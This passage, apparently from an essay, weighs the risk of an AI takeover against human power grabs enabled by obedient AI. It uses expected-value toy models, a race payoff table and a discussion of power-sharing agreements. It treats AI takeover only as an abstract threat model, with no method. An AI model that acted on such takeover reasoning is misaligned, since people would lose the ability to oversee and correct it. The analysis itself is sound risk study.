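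The two participants disagreed about how far training on human writing would give AI human values. We can think of AI systems as our children, who will do things we didn't plan but might still admire, but it may be just as accurate to think of them as companies that go on maximising profit after everyone who wanted the money has gone.

At a low risk, the value of B makes little difference to the central example. If B is 20 instead of zero, halving a 2% risk is worth 0.76 instead of 0.96. Even if B is 60, the same as narrow human control, halving the risk is still worth 0.36, so the total changes by only 0.6. At a 40% risk, raising B from zero to 60 lowers the benefit from 19.2 to 7.2. Someone with a low estimate of the risk therefore learns more from studying human power grabs than from studying what AI would do with the universe.

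The comparison matters more when safety work replaces one kind of takeover with the other. Suppose alignment research prevents an AI takeover, but a small group then uses the obedient AI to seize power. With B at 20 and narrow control at 60, the research gains 40, half of what it would have gained if control had stayed broad. If Davidson is right and the human rulers would be worse than the AI, the research does harm. One LessWrong reader added that we should compare worlds where alignment barely succeeds with worlds where it barely fails, because an AI whose alignment barely fails may still have some human values.

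### Three hard cases

Suppose a cautious authoritarian state would run a 1% risk of catastrophe and produce a future worth 60, while a careless democracy would run a 10% risk and produce one worth 100. The expected values are 59.4 and 90, so the democracy is better unless its risk is above about 41%. If both risks are ten times smaller, the values are 59.9 and 99, and the state's caution makes little difference. But if authoritarian rule would soon end and the future under the state were worth 95, the state would be better at the original risks, by 94.05 to 90. Which is better then depends on whether the regime would last, which outsiders can't know in advance.

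A company with good intentions but no accountability might produce a better future than broad control by a quarrelsome public. Suppose the future would be worth 100 under broad control, 110 under the company if it stayed good, and 20 if the company went bad. Control by the company would then have the higher expected value only if its chance of staying good were above 89%. Even good leaders retire, lose boardroom fights or come under pressure from governments. If there were a 2% chance each year that somebody worse took over permanently, the company's chance of staying good would fall below 89% within six years. The company's present character is therefore weak evidence of how it would use permanent power.

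Wide access avoids relying on any one group, but it lets more people misuse the technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that the result depends on whether people can monitor powerful systems, challenge decisions and correct mistakes. If wide access cuts the narrow group's chance of control from 10% to 5%, but misuse raises the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 4%, the expected value is 0.96 × 98 = 94.08, the same as without wide access. If misuse only raised the risk from 0.2% to 0.4%, wide access would be better, at 97.6 compared with 95.8. Misuse could also kill millions without ending humanity, and we would have to subtract those deaths separately.

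### Who can judge

Governments and companies rarely conclude that a rival should have the technology instead. Suppose two equally matched rivals each value a future under their own control at 100 and one under the other's at 60. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. Either can rush, which adds three percentage points to the risk and, if the other doesn't rush, raises its own chance of winning to 60%. If both rush, their chances stay equal and the risk is 8%. Here is the expected value of each choice to one of them:

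| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 78.4 | 72.2 |
| Rush | 79.8 | 73.6 |

Rushing looks better to each side whatever its rival does, so both rush and end up with 73.6, although each would have had 78.4 if both had been careful. Believing that the world would be better off under its control is enough to make each side rush, and this can increase a small risk.

An outsider judging an actor might do better to look at facts that don't depend on sharing its values, such as whether courts can overrule it and whether its own people can remove it or safely report wrongdoing. These facts suggest who could be stopped after a mistake, though they don't show who would create the best future.

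MacAskill recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, a condition in which many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible and people make major decisions thoughtfully. People can prefer viatopia without knowing what the best future looks like. Rules that divide power could serve the same purpose. For example, a company might require several people to approve any change to a model's goals, and an army might use only AI that refuses illegal orders.

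These rules still require judgement. Somebody has to enforce them, and an enforcer strong enough to control every AI developer could become the narrow group the rules were meant to prevent. Competition may also upset a balance between several actors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those who don't prioritise gaining power tend to lose influence to those who do.

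Rivals who will never agree on which of them would be better in control might still agree to share it. If each of the two in the table values shared control at 90, an enforceable agreement is worth 0.98 × 90 = 88.2 to both, more than the 79.8 either could expect from breaking it and rushing. But if one of them gets so far ahead that rushing would give it a 90% chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth 0.95 × 96 = 91.2 to the leader. On these numbers, the leader has reason to keep the agreement only while its chance of winning a race is below about 82%, so the two have to make the agreement enforceable before either is that far ahead.
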